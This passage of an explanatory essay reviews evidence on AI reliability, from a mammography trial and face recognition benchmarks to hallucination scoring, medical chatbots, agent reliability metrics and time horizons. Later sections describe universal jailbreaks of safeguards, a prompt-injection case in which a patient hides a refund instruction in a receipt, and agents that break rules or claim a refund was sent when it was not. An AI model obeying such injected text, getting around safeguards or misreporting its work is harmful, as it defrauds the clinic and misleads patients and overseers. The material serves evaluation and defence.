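The evidence for breast screening is much stronger. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the main results of the MASAI trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this standard double reading or screening with AI. In the AI group, the software gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, and marked suspicious spots for them. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) cites earlier results from the trial: radiologists had 44 per cent less reading to do in the AI group, and 29 per cent more cancers were detected.

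Finding more cancers does not always help patients, because some tumours grow too slowly to ever cause harm. The trial's main outcome was therefore *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of the last one. These include cancers that screening missed and cancers that grew quickly afterwards. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group.

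ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports this as a 12 per cent reduction. That is the best single estimate, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a 35 per cent reduction to an 18 per cent increase. The trial therefore did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. It was designed to show something more modest, that radiologists could read much less without letting many more cancers through. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20 per cent, and the results ruled out anything above 18.

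The claim about aggressive cancers is even less certain. The AI group had 38 interval cancers that had grown past a certain size or spread into nearby tissue, against 48 in the control group. With counts this small, chance alone would often produce a gap of ten. Gommers and colleagues present these comparisons only as descriptions, but the headlines left out that caution.

Specificity was 98.5 per cent in both groups, so the AI group had no more false alarms. Sensitivity was 80.5 per cent with AI and 73.8 per cent without, a difference that chance alone would produce only about three times in a hundred. The trial calculated sensitivity as the share of all known cancers that screening found, and the AI group had more known cancers. The published rates imply that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. Interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening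 rounds, fell by only 0.2 per 1,000, so most of the 1.4 extra cancers would probably not have been diagnosed within two years without AI. Some may have been dangerous tumours caught early, but others may have been harmless and treated unnecessarily. Later screening rounds should help to separate the two, because catching tumours early should leave fewer to find next time.

MASAI tested radiologists working with AI, so it provides little evidence about AI reading alone. It also compared them with double reading, which many countries do not have. The main results do not include deaths from breast cancer, which would take many more years to count. Still, the researchers randomised more than 100,000 women and then waited to see who became ill. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* described it as the only randomised trial of AI-supported mammography to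 have reported results.

### Faces

Face recognition has had no trial like MASAI, but it has a very thorough public benchmark. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests algorithms that developers submit, and publishes their error rates. It tests *one-to-one* comparison, where the software decides whether two photographs show the same person, as when a traveller presents a passport at a border gate. It also tests *one-to-many* search, where the software looks for a face in a database, as when the police have a picture of an unknown suspect.

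For one-to-one comparison, the *false match rate* is how often the software accepts photographs of two different people as the same person. The *false non-match rate* is how often it fails to match two photographs of one person. As with the scan reader, moving the threshold lowers one rate and raises the other. NIST's update of March 2026 covered more than 350 algorithms. According to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*, the one in 112th place on photographs from border crossings failed to match 1.08 per cent of pairs showing the same person, at a threshold that allowed one false match per million pairs of different people.

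Searching a database is harder because every face in it could produce a false match. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match follows the pass@k formula, with false matches in place of successes and faces in place of attempts. If one comparison in a million gives a false match, a search of 10,000 faces has about a 1 per cent chance of producing one, and a search of a million faces has a 63 per cent chance. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* warns that some algorithms do not search by making separate comparisons, so the formula does not fit them and they must be tested directly. Developers can set a stricter threshold for a bigger database, but this causes more misses. In July 2024, ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* put the miss rate of a leading search algorithm, from the Japanese company NEC, at 0.15 per cent. The rankings have since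 changed, and in August 2026 IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French vendor, announced top results in the latest one-to-many test.

These error rates come from good photographs. NIST (2020) attributed the low rates in its search tests largely to excellent mugshots, taken by an attendant with the subject's cooperation. A camera above a shop door photographs people without either. In its summary of a study of face recognition for boarding aircraft, NIST (2021) noted that the study had not covered the choice of camera and recommended that officials run their own tests on site.

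Rarity matters as much in face recognition as it does in medicine. If a stadium scans 50,000 spectators for ten people on a banned list, and the software wrongly flags one innocent spectator in 1,000, it will flag about 50 innocent people. Even if it also finds all ten banned people, five alarms in six will be false. In a police investigation, the software may have no similarity threshold and return a list of the most similar faces for a person to examine. It will return these faces even if the suspect is not in the database. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) also cautions against reading the similarity score as the probability of a match.

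### Differences between groups

Failures to match and false matches vary between groups of people for different reasons. Failures to match depend heavily on the quality of the photograph. According to NIST, poor lighting can leave dark skin underexposed or fair skin overexposed, and a camera at a fixed height photographs very tall or very short people at an awkward angle. A border agency can partly fix this with better lights and cameras. False matches happen even with perfect photographs, so better cameras will not prevent them. They happen mainly because some people's faces are similar, and an algorithm may be worse at telling apart people from a group that was scarce in its training data.

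NIST's large 2019 study found that rates of false matches often differed between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while rates of missed matches usually differed by a factor of less than 3. With high-quality photographs, false matches were most common among West African, East African and East Asian people, and least common among Eastern Europeans.

The 2025 explanation gives more recent examples from searches of a database of about 350,000 people. With one algorithm, searches for East Asian women who were not in the database produced a false match about 200 times as often as searches for Eastern European women. With another, the false match rate for West African women was about 19 times the rate for Eastern European women. With a third, no group's rate was more than 3 times that of Eastern European women.

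Part of this difference comes from the make-up of the database, as NIST points out. The database held more than three times as many East Asian women as Eastern European women, which gave each search for an East Asian woman more chances of a false match, but that accounts for only a small part of a 200-fold difference. It held fewer than half as many West African women as Eastern European women, so the gap for West African women is probably wider than 19 to 1 per person in the database.

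Differences of this size are avoidable, because some algorithms have smaller ones. NIST found in 2019 that the search algorithms with the most equal false positive rates across groups were also among the most accurate. A buyer can look up the figures for each group, but has to apply them to the right threshold. An operator normally sets one threshold for everybody, because the software cannot adjust it to a person it has not yet identified. An airport that bases its threshold on an average over all travellers may therefore have far more false matches among East Asian women than it planned for.

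NIST's figures all come from stored photographs, so they do not measure how many impostors a border gate stops or how many innocent shoppers a security guard follows. The limited evidence on outcomes comes mostly from failures, including several wrongful arrests after police relied on a face match. In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using face recognition for surveillance for five years, after finding that its system had produced thousands of false matches. Some algorithms in NIST's tests might have done much better in those shops, but nobody can tell from the tests by how much.

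## How reliable are systems that generate text and images?

A scan reader's answer is either right or wrong, but the letter explaining the result to the woman has no single right version, and two good doctors would word it differently. A bad letter might state something false, leave out the next appointment or frighten her for no reason.

The chance of an error also depends on the letter's length. If a letter makes 20 statements, each with an independent 99 per cent chance of being right, it has only about an 82 per cent chance of containing no false statements. A vendor could truthfully advertise either figure, so the clinic needs to ask whether an error rate is per statement or per letter.

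### Marking an open answer

The cheapest method is an *answer key*. The tester asks only questions with a short, fixed answer, such as a date or one of four options, and a program compares the model's answers with the key. But no key can list every acceptable version of the letter, so the tester measures what the model knows about breast cancer instead of how well it writes to patients. The key may also contain mistakes, and the model may have seen the questions in training.

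*Human raters* can mark the letter itself, usually against a list of criteria. They are slow and expensive, and two raters may give the same letter different marks. A rater in a hurry can also miss a plausible-sounding false sentence, the kind language models tend to produce.

Images are even harder to test. A program can check whether an image contains the three red cups a user asked for, but testers often rely on votes. People see two images made from the same request and choose one without knowing which system made which. These votes measure what people like, so an attractive diagram of the lungs with a lobe missing could easily beat an ugly but correct one.

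A *model judge* is a second language model that marks an answer against set criteria. It can mark thousands of letters in an afternoon. But if the judge and the model that wrote the answer have the same gap in their knowledge, the judge will miss the error, the same danger as with the second AI system that reviewed refunds. In *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026) tested 29 models on the facts of his own life, where he could recognise every mistake. Leading models, acting as judges, had an F1 score of 0.93 out of 1 at identifying known false statements. F1 combines the share of false statements that the judge catches with the share of its alarms that are right. The result is good, but the test covered only one man's biography.

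Model judges need to be checked against something other than another judge. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, describes one such check in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025). The institute uses model judges to mark written laboratory instructions out of ten, and it then tried some of the instructions in a real laboratory to check the marks. The only equivalent for a clinic's letters is to ask patients what they understood.

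### Why models guess

Language models often state falsehoods in the same confident tone as facts, which is known as *hallucination*. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to how developers train and test models.

A language model starts by learning to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. It learns spelling well because spelling follows patterns that recur throughout the text, but a stranger's birthday follows no pattern and may appear only once or never. In a simplified setting, Kalai and colleagues prove that after this first stage of training, a model's error rate on such facts will be at least roughly the share of them that appeared exactly once in the text. If a fifth of the birthdays appeared once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong, even if the text contained no mistakes. The proof assumes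 that the model's probabilities broadly match the frequencies in its training text.

Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but most tests give developers a reason not to do this. Suppose a test awards one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. If a model has a 10 per cent chance of being right, guessing earns 0.1 points on average and abstaining earns zero, so it should always guess. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth gave partial credit at best. Some of the ten use models to grade answers, and these may occasionally mark a wrong guess as correct, which increases the advantage of guessing.

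A penalty for wrong answers changes the sums. If an error costs L points, a model with probability p of being right expects to score

p − (1 − p) × L

This is above zero only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). A tester who wants answering to pay only above some level of confidence t should therefore set

L = t/(1 − t)

For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75 ÷ 0.25, or 3 points. At 80 per cent confidence, a model's expected score for answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. At 70 per cent, the expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points, so it should abstain. Kalai and colleagues also want testers to state the penalty in the question, as some school exams do, so that a model can adapt to it.

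*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the version of the work published in *Nature*, tested this on four leading models with 4,326 short factual questions. When the penalty for a wrong answer was 3 points, all four models scored below zero, which is worse than if they had answered "I don't know" every time.

The same experiment shows that a system's accuracy score can fall when the system improves. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-5 answer each question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. Its accuracy fell from 49 to 42 per cent, while its wrong answers fell from about 44 to 14 per cent of the questions. Most people would prefer the version that abstains for anything important, but it would rank lower on a leaderboard based on accuracy.

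Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI when they wrote the 2025 paper, and their argument shifts some of the blame from the models to the tests. The argument seems right about the incentive, but the paper does not measure how much of the problem comes from scoring. Nobody therefore knows how far hallucination would fall if every benchmark changed its rules. No single penalty for wrong answers is correct for every use, because a wrong opening time wastes a patient's trip while a wrong dose could kill her.

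### Benchmarks that count wrong answers

Some newer tests report errors and abstentions separately. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), by Jackson, Keating and colleagues at the testing company Artificial Analysis, contains 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Each wrong answer therefore loses one point, and answering raises the expected score only when the answer is more than 50 per cent likely to be right. When the test came out in November 2025, only three models scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8.

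Scores have since risen quickly. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with 44 in September 2026, according to Artificial Analysis. Artificial Analysis then removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the revised test, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with 54 in October 2026.

The test also reports a *hallucination rate*. This is the share of wrong answers among all the responses that were not fully correct, so it shows what a model does when it does not know. Together with the other published figures, it allows a rough breakdown for two of the leading models:

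| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 68% | 59% |
| Wrong | 22% | 5% |
| Declined or partly right | 10% | 37% |
| Net score (an error costs 1 point) | 46 | 54 |
| Score if an error cost 3 points | about 2 | about 45 |

Claude Fable 5.1, from Anthropic, answered more questions correctly and would rank first on accuracy alone. It would be the better choice for a researcher who checks every answer. If the clinic sent answers to patients unchecked, Gemini 4 Carbon would be much safer, because it got about one question in 20 wrong, while Claude Fable 5.1 got more than one in five wrong. The bottom row is only an illustration, since a model told about the higher penalty might decline to answer more often.

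A buyer also should not go by the hallucination rate alone, because a model that declined every question would score zero. The lowest rate in September was 1 per cent, from a very small model called MiniCPM5-1B. All these percentages come from deliberately difficult questions, so they do not predict how often a model will get an appointment reminder wrong.

### News and law

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, tested how well AI assistants answer questions about the news. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context and the separation of fact from opinion, and checked for opinions added by the assistants.

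The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of the answers. The most common was poor sourcing, such as a link to a page that did not support the claim, which was a significant problem in 31 per cent of answers. Accuracy was a significant problem in 20 per cent. Gemini raised the overall figure, with significant problems in 76 per cent of its answers, compared with 30 to 37 per cent for the others.

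Results varied widely by subject. Excluding problems with sourcing, the journalists found significant problems in 9 per cent of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup and 47 per cent of answers about the changing death toll of an earthquake in Myanmar. The assistants refused to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions, a total that includes extra questions added by individual broadcasters. Kalai and colleagues would expect so few refusals from models that learned to guess.

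The 45 per cent figure warrants caution. Each question included an instruction to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. Most people do not add such an instruction, and it may have given the assistants more chances to misattribute a claim. The raters also work for organisations that compete with AI assistants for audiences, and the EBU has been pressing regulators to act on the issue. The nearest thing to a replication is the BBC's comparison with its own earlier round, which showed the share of answers with significant problems falling from 51 to 37 per cent, though the assistants have changed again since then.

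Judges have fined some lawyers for citing cases that a chatbot made up. In 2024, researchers at Stanford and Yale put about 200 questions to legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. These tools search a database of real law before they answer, which the vendors had advertised as a way to prevent invented cases. Between 17 and 33 per cent of the tools' answers contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support the claim. GPT-4, without a legal database, did worse. Some of the questions included false premises, so these error rates don't represent ordinary legal work, and the tools may have improved in the two years since.

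One current legal benchmark is stricter about such errors. It is Artificial Analysis's version of a test by the legal AI company Harvey, and it has 120 tasks from 24 areas of practice. Work that contains a serious hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other criterion.

### Patients and chatbots

A model that can produce the right answer may still be of little use to the person who asks. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested this with 1,298 people in the UK. Doctors wrote ten medical scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three chatbots or to a control group whose members could use whatever they normally would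 at home.

When the researchers gave the full scenarios straight to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition 95 per cent of the time. With a person in between, most of that disappeared:

| | At least one relevant condition named |
|---|---|
| Model alone, with the full scenario | 91–99%, depending on the model |
| Model, at some point in a conversation with a participant | 66–73% |
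| Participant, in the final answer | Less than 34.5% |

A little under half of the control group named a relevant condition, compared with about a third of the chatbot users (an odds ratio of 1.76). The groups showed no clear difference in choosing what to do, and most people in every group chose wrongly.

In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out important details. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, but only a third of these were right, and participants were not very good at picking out the right ones. When two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

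Ordinary tests would have given little warning of these problems. Bean and colleagues gave the models medical exam questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80 per cent while the people using it succeeded less than 20 per cent of the time. When they replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient, the simulated patients did better than the real people, and the two sets of results were only weakly related. HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark of 5,000 health conversations, scores models' replies against criteria that doctors wrote, but it does not measure what patients do after reading them.

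The trial is worth repeating for two reasons. The models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, were already old when the study came out, and a newer chatbot might ask better questions before it answers. The participants were also healthy people acting out a story, and someone in real pain might describe it more fully, or panic and describe it worse. But even with these older models, lack of knowledge was not the main problem, so a higher exam score alone would not show that the problem had gone away.

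Medical training seems to help. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial with 68 students. Those with access to a language model chose the correct diagnosis 77.5 per cent of the time, compared with 32.4 per cent for those without. Medical students know which symptoms matter and can recognise a sensible suggestion, which many of Bean's participants apparently could not do. The trial used only a few cases, and the control group got no diagnoses right in one of them, so the benefit could be very different for other diseases.

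More evidence of this kind would help. The review *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* found 21 relevant sources, of which only five were empirical studies or tests of models.

### Refusals and filters

A chatbot that answers every question correctly can still do harm, if one of the questions is how to make a weapon. AI companies therefore train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and many add filters that check requests and replies. *Red-teaming* tests these safeguards by having people or programs try to get past them. It measures how much effort it takes to obtain a forbidden answer, which is a separate matter from whether the answer is right. (Instructions hidden in material that an agent reads are a different problem again.)

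The UK AI Security Institute looked for *universal jailbreaks*, ways around the safeguards that work for many different harmful requests. It found one for every system it tested, but the effort varied widely. An expert needed about 10 minutes to get one leading system to answer requests about biological misuse, and more than seven hours to do the same with another released six months later.

Seven hours is still not long for a determined group, although the institute expects a novice would need far longer than its experts. The comparison also covers only two systems and one subject, which is among the most heavily defended. The institute found that safeguards against other harmful requests were often much easier to bypass, and that simple, widely known attacks worked on some recent systems. Safeguards are weakest on *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, because users can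 remove the safeguards.

The institute found almost no relationship between a model's capability, measured by its score on a difficult science test, and its resistance to attack. It concluded that the strength of the safeguards depends mostly on how much work the company puts into them.

One successful attack proves that a safeguard can fail, but a failed attack is only weak evidence that it works, because a more skilled attacker may succeed. Evaluators also need to consider how many harmless requests a system refuses. A chatbot that refused every question about viruses would be hard to misuse, but it would also refuse a clinic's legitimate questions.

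### Novices in a laboratory

A broken safeguard matters more the more the model could help somebody do harm. Benchmarks suggest that it could help a great deal. According to the institute, the best models in 2025 scored up to 60 per cent higher than experts with doctorates on open-ended biology questions, and almost 90 per cent higher on questions about failed experiments. But a person would still have to carry out the advice in a laboratory.

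In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models help novices do laboratory work. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading language models without their usual safety filters. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks that together resembled the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many completed the three central tasks.

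Four of the 77 people with language models succeeded (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). With only nine successes, the trial could not measure the models' effect precisely. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the chance of success by three quarters or more than doubled it.

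The other results lean towards a modest benefit. The group with language models did better on four of the five tasks, and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that the models raised the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by a factor of about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

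The models often gave wrong answers about which materials to use, and participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Participants who had the models considered them less useful by the end than near the start, while those without them became more convinced that the models would have helped.

The institute's studies are less reassuring. It found that non-experts with a language model had 4.7 times the odds of writing workable instructions for a virus experiment, compared with non-experts who had only the internet. Hong's trial does not contradict this, because writing a procedure takes much less skill than carrying it out. The institute also reports that novices with a model succeeded at difficult laboratory tasks, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. But it gives no success rate for a comparison group, and the heaviest users may have succeeded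 because they were the most determined.

The models that Hong and colleagues tested are now more than a year old, and all the participants were beginners. People with some laboratory training might gain more from the same advice, because they would already have the manual skills that a chatbot cannot supply.

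## How reliably do AI agents complete tasks?

The clinic's billing agent works in a loop. It reads the patient's complaint that she paid twice, along with the clinic's refund rules, and plans a first step, such as looking up her payments. Then it calls a tool by writing a short structured request, which the *harness*, the software around the model, passes to the payment system. The reply goes into the text that the model reads next. The agent plans again and repeats the cycle until it judges the task finished or reaches a step limit.

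The agent can make errors at every stage. It may read two separate visits as one double payment, or plan to send the money before checking whether a clerk has already done so. It may enter the wrong amount in the request. If the payment system returns an error message, the agent may take it to mean that there were no payments. It may also stop too early and tell the patient that her money is on its way without having sent it.

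Errors spread because everything the agent has read and written stays in one growing text. A wrong amount from step two is still there at step seven, with nothing marking it as doubtful. The agent's actions also change the world, so a second attempt can do new damage. If the payment system sends the refund but the confirmation gets lost, an agent that tries again will pay the patient twice. The loop also gives the agent chances to recover. If it checked the account before trying again, it would see that the money had left.

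### Twelve measures

A success rate doesn't show most of this. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University measured agents in twelve ways, using ideas from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill people. They used two benchmarks to test 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026.

The first, GAIA, has questions with short, fixed answers that take several steps to find, such as searching the web and then reading a spreadsheet. Rabanser and colleagues used 165 of them. People usually get more than 90 per cent right. The second, τ-bench (tau-bench), is closer to the clinic's problem. An agent deals with a simulated airline customer, looking up and changing bookings under a written policy. A program then compares the final database with the correct one. Errors such as wrong answer keys affected 24 of the 50 original airline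 tasks, so the main results cover only the other 26. Each agent attempted every task five times.

| Group | Measures | What the researchers compared |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome; mix of actions; order of actions; cost and time | Five runs of the same task |
| Robustness | Tool faults; changed data formats; reworded requests | Success rates with and without the disturbance |
| Predictability | Calibration; discrimination; Brier score, which combines the two | The agent's stated confidence and the actual result |
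| Safety | Compliance with rules; severity of violations | The record of each run and a list of rules |

Outcome consistency is the average of (2p − 1)^2 over all tasks, where p is the agent's success rate on a task. The erratic agent, with p = 0.9, scored 0.64, while p = 0.5 gives a score of zero. The score is easier to interpret when converted into the probability that two attempts at the same task end differently, which is 2p(1 − p), or half of one minus the score. This probability is 18 per cent for p = 0.9 and 50 per cent for p = 0.5.

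Measuring consistency over only five runs makes agents look slightly more consistent than they are. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task will often succeed four times out of five by luck, so its average consistency score will be about 0.2 instead of zero. An earlier version of the formula made agents look less consistent than they are, because it gave a task zero unless all five runs agreed, according to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a website with the latest results. Four outside readers spotted the mistake, and the researchers corrected it.

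The robustness tests made tools fail at random, changed the format of dates and field names, and reworded requests in the style of a hurried customer, with typos and abbreviations. Most models handled the faults and new formats well. Rewording caused more trouble, especially on GAIA, where a slightly different reading of the question can lead to a different search.

The fault test was milder than it sounds, though. The harness was set to disrupt 20 per cent of tool calls, but in the published code outline it retries each disrupted call up to three times, with a 30, 50 and 70 per cent chance of recovery on successive attempts. If the experiments followed that outline, a fault reached the agent in only about 2 per cent of calls.

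To measure predictability, the researchers asked each agent after every run to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. *Calibration* is how well these ratings match the success rate. Suppose the billing agent gets 80 refunds in 100 right and reports 80 per cent confidence in all of them. It is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help a clerk who has time to check only 20 refunds decide which to check. The clerk needs *discrimination*, measured as the chance that the agent rated a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

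### What improved and what did not

The oldest results for τ-bench come from Sierra, which built it. In June 2024, the best agents completed fewer than half of the tasks, and only about 25 per cent when they had to succeed eight times in a row. The newer scores below come from Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. They use the 26 corrected tasks, so they are not directly comparable with Sierra's.

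| | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Calibration | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Discrimination | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| No rule broken | 36% | 95% | 94% |

Rule-breaking fell most, from nearly two thirds of cases with Claude 3 Haiku, a small model, to about 6 per cent with GPT-5.5. The remaining violations still matter for a billing agent, because the most common kind across all the models was charging or refunding the wrong amount. GPT-5.5's violations had an average severity of 0.6, on a scale where 0.5 is medium and 1 is high, although this average is based on few violations.

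Calibration also improved greatly, but consistency rose only from 0.76 to 0.83 while the success rate almost quadrupled. This comparison is a little unfair to the newer models, because much of Claude 3 Haiku's consistency score comes from tasks it fails every time. An agent that starts to succeed occasionally at such a task becomes more useful but scores lower on consistency.

Princeton found GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 no more reliable on GAIA than the models they replaced. GPT-5.5 answered 62.8 per cent of the questions correctly, with an outcome consistency of 0.60, according to Princeton's *Benchmark* entry for GAIA. After correction for the small number of runs, that consistency score means two attempts at the same question would end differently about a quarter of the time.

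It helps to keep the measures separate because a newer model can improve on some and get worse on others. According to Princeton's *Provider* entry for Google, the success rate on GAIA rose from 46.7 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 79.2 per cent for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and outcome consistency rose from 0.73 to 0.84. But discrimination fell from 0.77 to 0.57, so the newer model's confidence ratings are of little help in identifying its failures.

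This would not show up in the overall reliability score, which measures predictability with the Brier score, and that tends to rise with accuracy. GPT-5.5 scored 0.84 for predictability on τ-bench. An agent that succeeded equally often but gave every task a confidence rating of 79.5 per cent would also have scored 0.84.

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. They used only two benchmarks, with one harness for each, and a different harness might change the results. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, judged whether agents had broken the rules, and it has the same weaknesses as any model judge. With 26 airline tasks, each task changes the success rate by almost four percentage points.

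The researchers also set *temperature*, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to zero wherever they could. This was not possible for models that reason before they answer, so some of their inconsistency may come from randomness that the researchers had reduced in older models. In late November 2026, the tracker still covered the same 15 models, the newest from May.

### Would a better agent need a reliability score?

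Rabanser and colleagues argue that agents will not necessarily become reliable as models improve. Accuracy guarantees consistency only when an agent never fails, and they say current agents are far from that on realistic tasks.

The objection is stronger than that reply suggests. An agent with an average success rate of *a* has an outcome consistency of at least (2*a* − 1)^2. The minimum is 0.36 at 80 per cent, 0.81 at 95 per cent and 0.96 at 99 per cent, so a sufficiently accurate agent must also be largely consistent.

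A highly accurate agent may still be unable to recognise its own failures. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) applies the Princeton measures to CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of published research from the original code and data. It reports an average pass rate of 93 per cent and an average stated confidence of 32.1 per cent. No agent appeared to do better than random guessing at telling its correct tasks from its incorrect ones. This may be partly chance, since the agents had few failures to recognise. Still, if a clinic used an agent that was right 93 per cent of the time but could not identify its errors, staff would have to check all of its work to find them.

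Harder tasks also bring the inconsistency back. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a November benchmark of engineering tasks in codebases that the agents have not seen before, gives five runs per task for much newer models:

| | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with at least 0.4 of the credit | 83% | 78% |
| Runs with full credit | 26.6% | 23.4% |
| Tasks with full credit at least once in five runs | 47 | 36 |
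| Tasks with full credit in all five runs | 9 | 15 |

The first two rows show how much partial credit can inflate an agent's score. Most runs completed a good part of the task, but only about a quarter finished it. Partial work may save an engineer some time when the task is writing a program, but a half-finished refund usually just makes work for the clerk.

The last two rows give the counts behind pass@5 and pass^5, and the two models rank in opposite orders on them. GPT-6 Astra was more consistent, but it succeeded all five times on only 15 of the 36 tasks it solved at least once.

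An agent's benchmark score can be steady even when its results on individual tasks are inconsistent. Claude Fable 5.1 varied more from run to run on the same task than any other model in the test, yet its total score was the most stable, because good runs on some tasks offset bad runs on others.

### Time horizons

A success rate is also a poor measure of how large a job an agent can handle. To estimate this, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, uses the *time horizon*, the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has models attempt the same tasks. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to work that takes a person two hours, though the agent may finish it in ten minutes.

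METR then fits a curve that relates a model's chance of success to the human time. One way to write it is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the 50 per cent horizon (the value of t at which the chance of success is one half), and b describes how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. For the chance to be 80 per cent, (t/h)^b must equal one quarter, so the 80 per cent horizon is h divided by 4^(1/b). The smaller b is, the further apart the two horizons are.

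An AI agent's time horizons at 50 and 80 per cent success can be very far apart. In late 2025, METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.5 were 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 per cent and 27 minutes at 80 per cent. If the model had a constant chance of failing in each minute's worth of work, its 80 per cent horizon would be about 93 minutes. The model therefore did worse on short tasks and better on long ones than a constant failure rate would predict.

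The clinic would want a success rate far above 80 per cent. Extending the same curve gives a horizon of about 7 minutes at 90 per cent and 7 seconds at 99 per cent. The last figure is unreliable, since a few short tasks with faulty scoring could produce it. Even so, a horizon of nearly five hours does not mean that the agent will handle a five-minute refund correctly every time.

Long horizons are uncertain for a different reason. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes ran from under 2 hours to more than 20, and METR said it did not have enough long tasks to set a firm upper limit. The uncertainty grows as models improve. Once a model completes most of the longest tasks, the task length at which it would succeed half the time lies beyond the data, and the estimate depends mainly on the assumed shape of the curve. METR's tasks also have clearer goals than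 most office work, and a program can usually score them.

### Instructions from strangers

All these tests assume that nobody is trying to make the agent fail. Rabanser and colleagues deliberately left attacks out. One such attack is *prompt injection*, in which somebody hides instructions in material the agent will read, such as a web page, an email or a tool's reply. A patient could upload a receipt and tell the agent, in a line of tiny print, that the clinic has approved a larger refund. The agent receives the clinic's rules and the receipt as parts of the same text. Developers train models to tell instructions from other content, but nothing in the design guarantees that the models will do so.

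How often an attack works depends heavily on how many attempts the attacker gets. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it published results from a test by the security company Gray Swan. A single attempt succeeded about one time in 20. With ten attempts, the attacker succeeded at least once in about a third of cases, and with 100 attempts in a little over 60 per cent. Other leading models at the time did worse.

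These figures work like pass@k, but count the attacker's successes instead of the agent's. If the attempts had been independent, at least one of ten attempts would have succeeded about 40 per cent of the time, and at least one of 100 almost always. The real figures were lower, which suggests that some attacks failed however often the attacker tried them, while others succeeded easily. Newer models may resist attacks better than these year-old results show, but an attacker who can send the billing agent 100 receipts needs only one to work.

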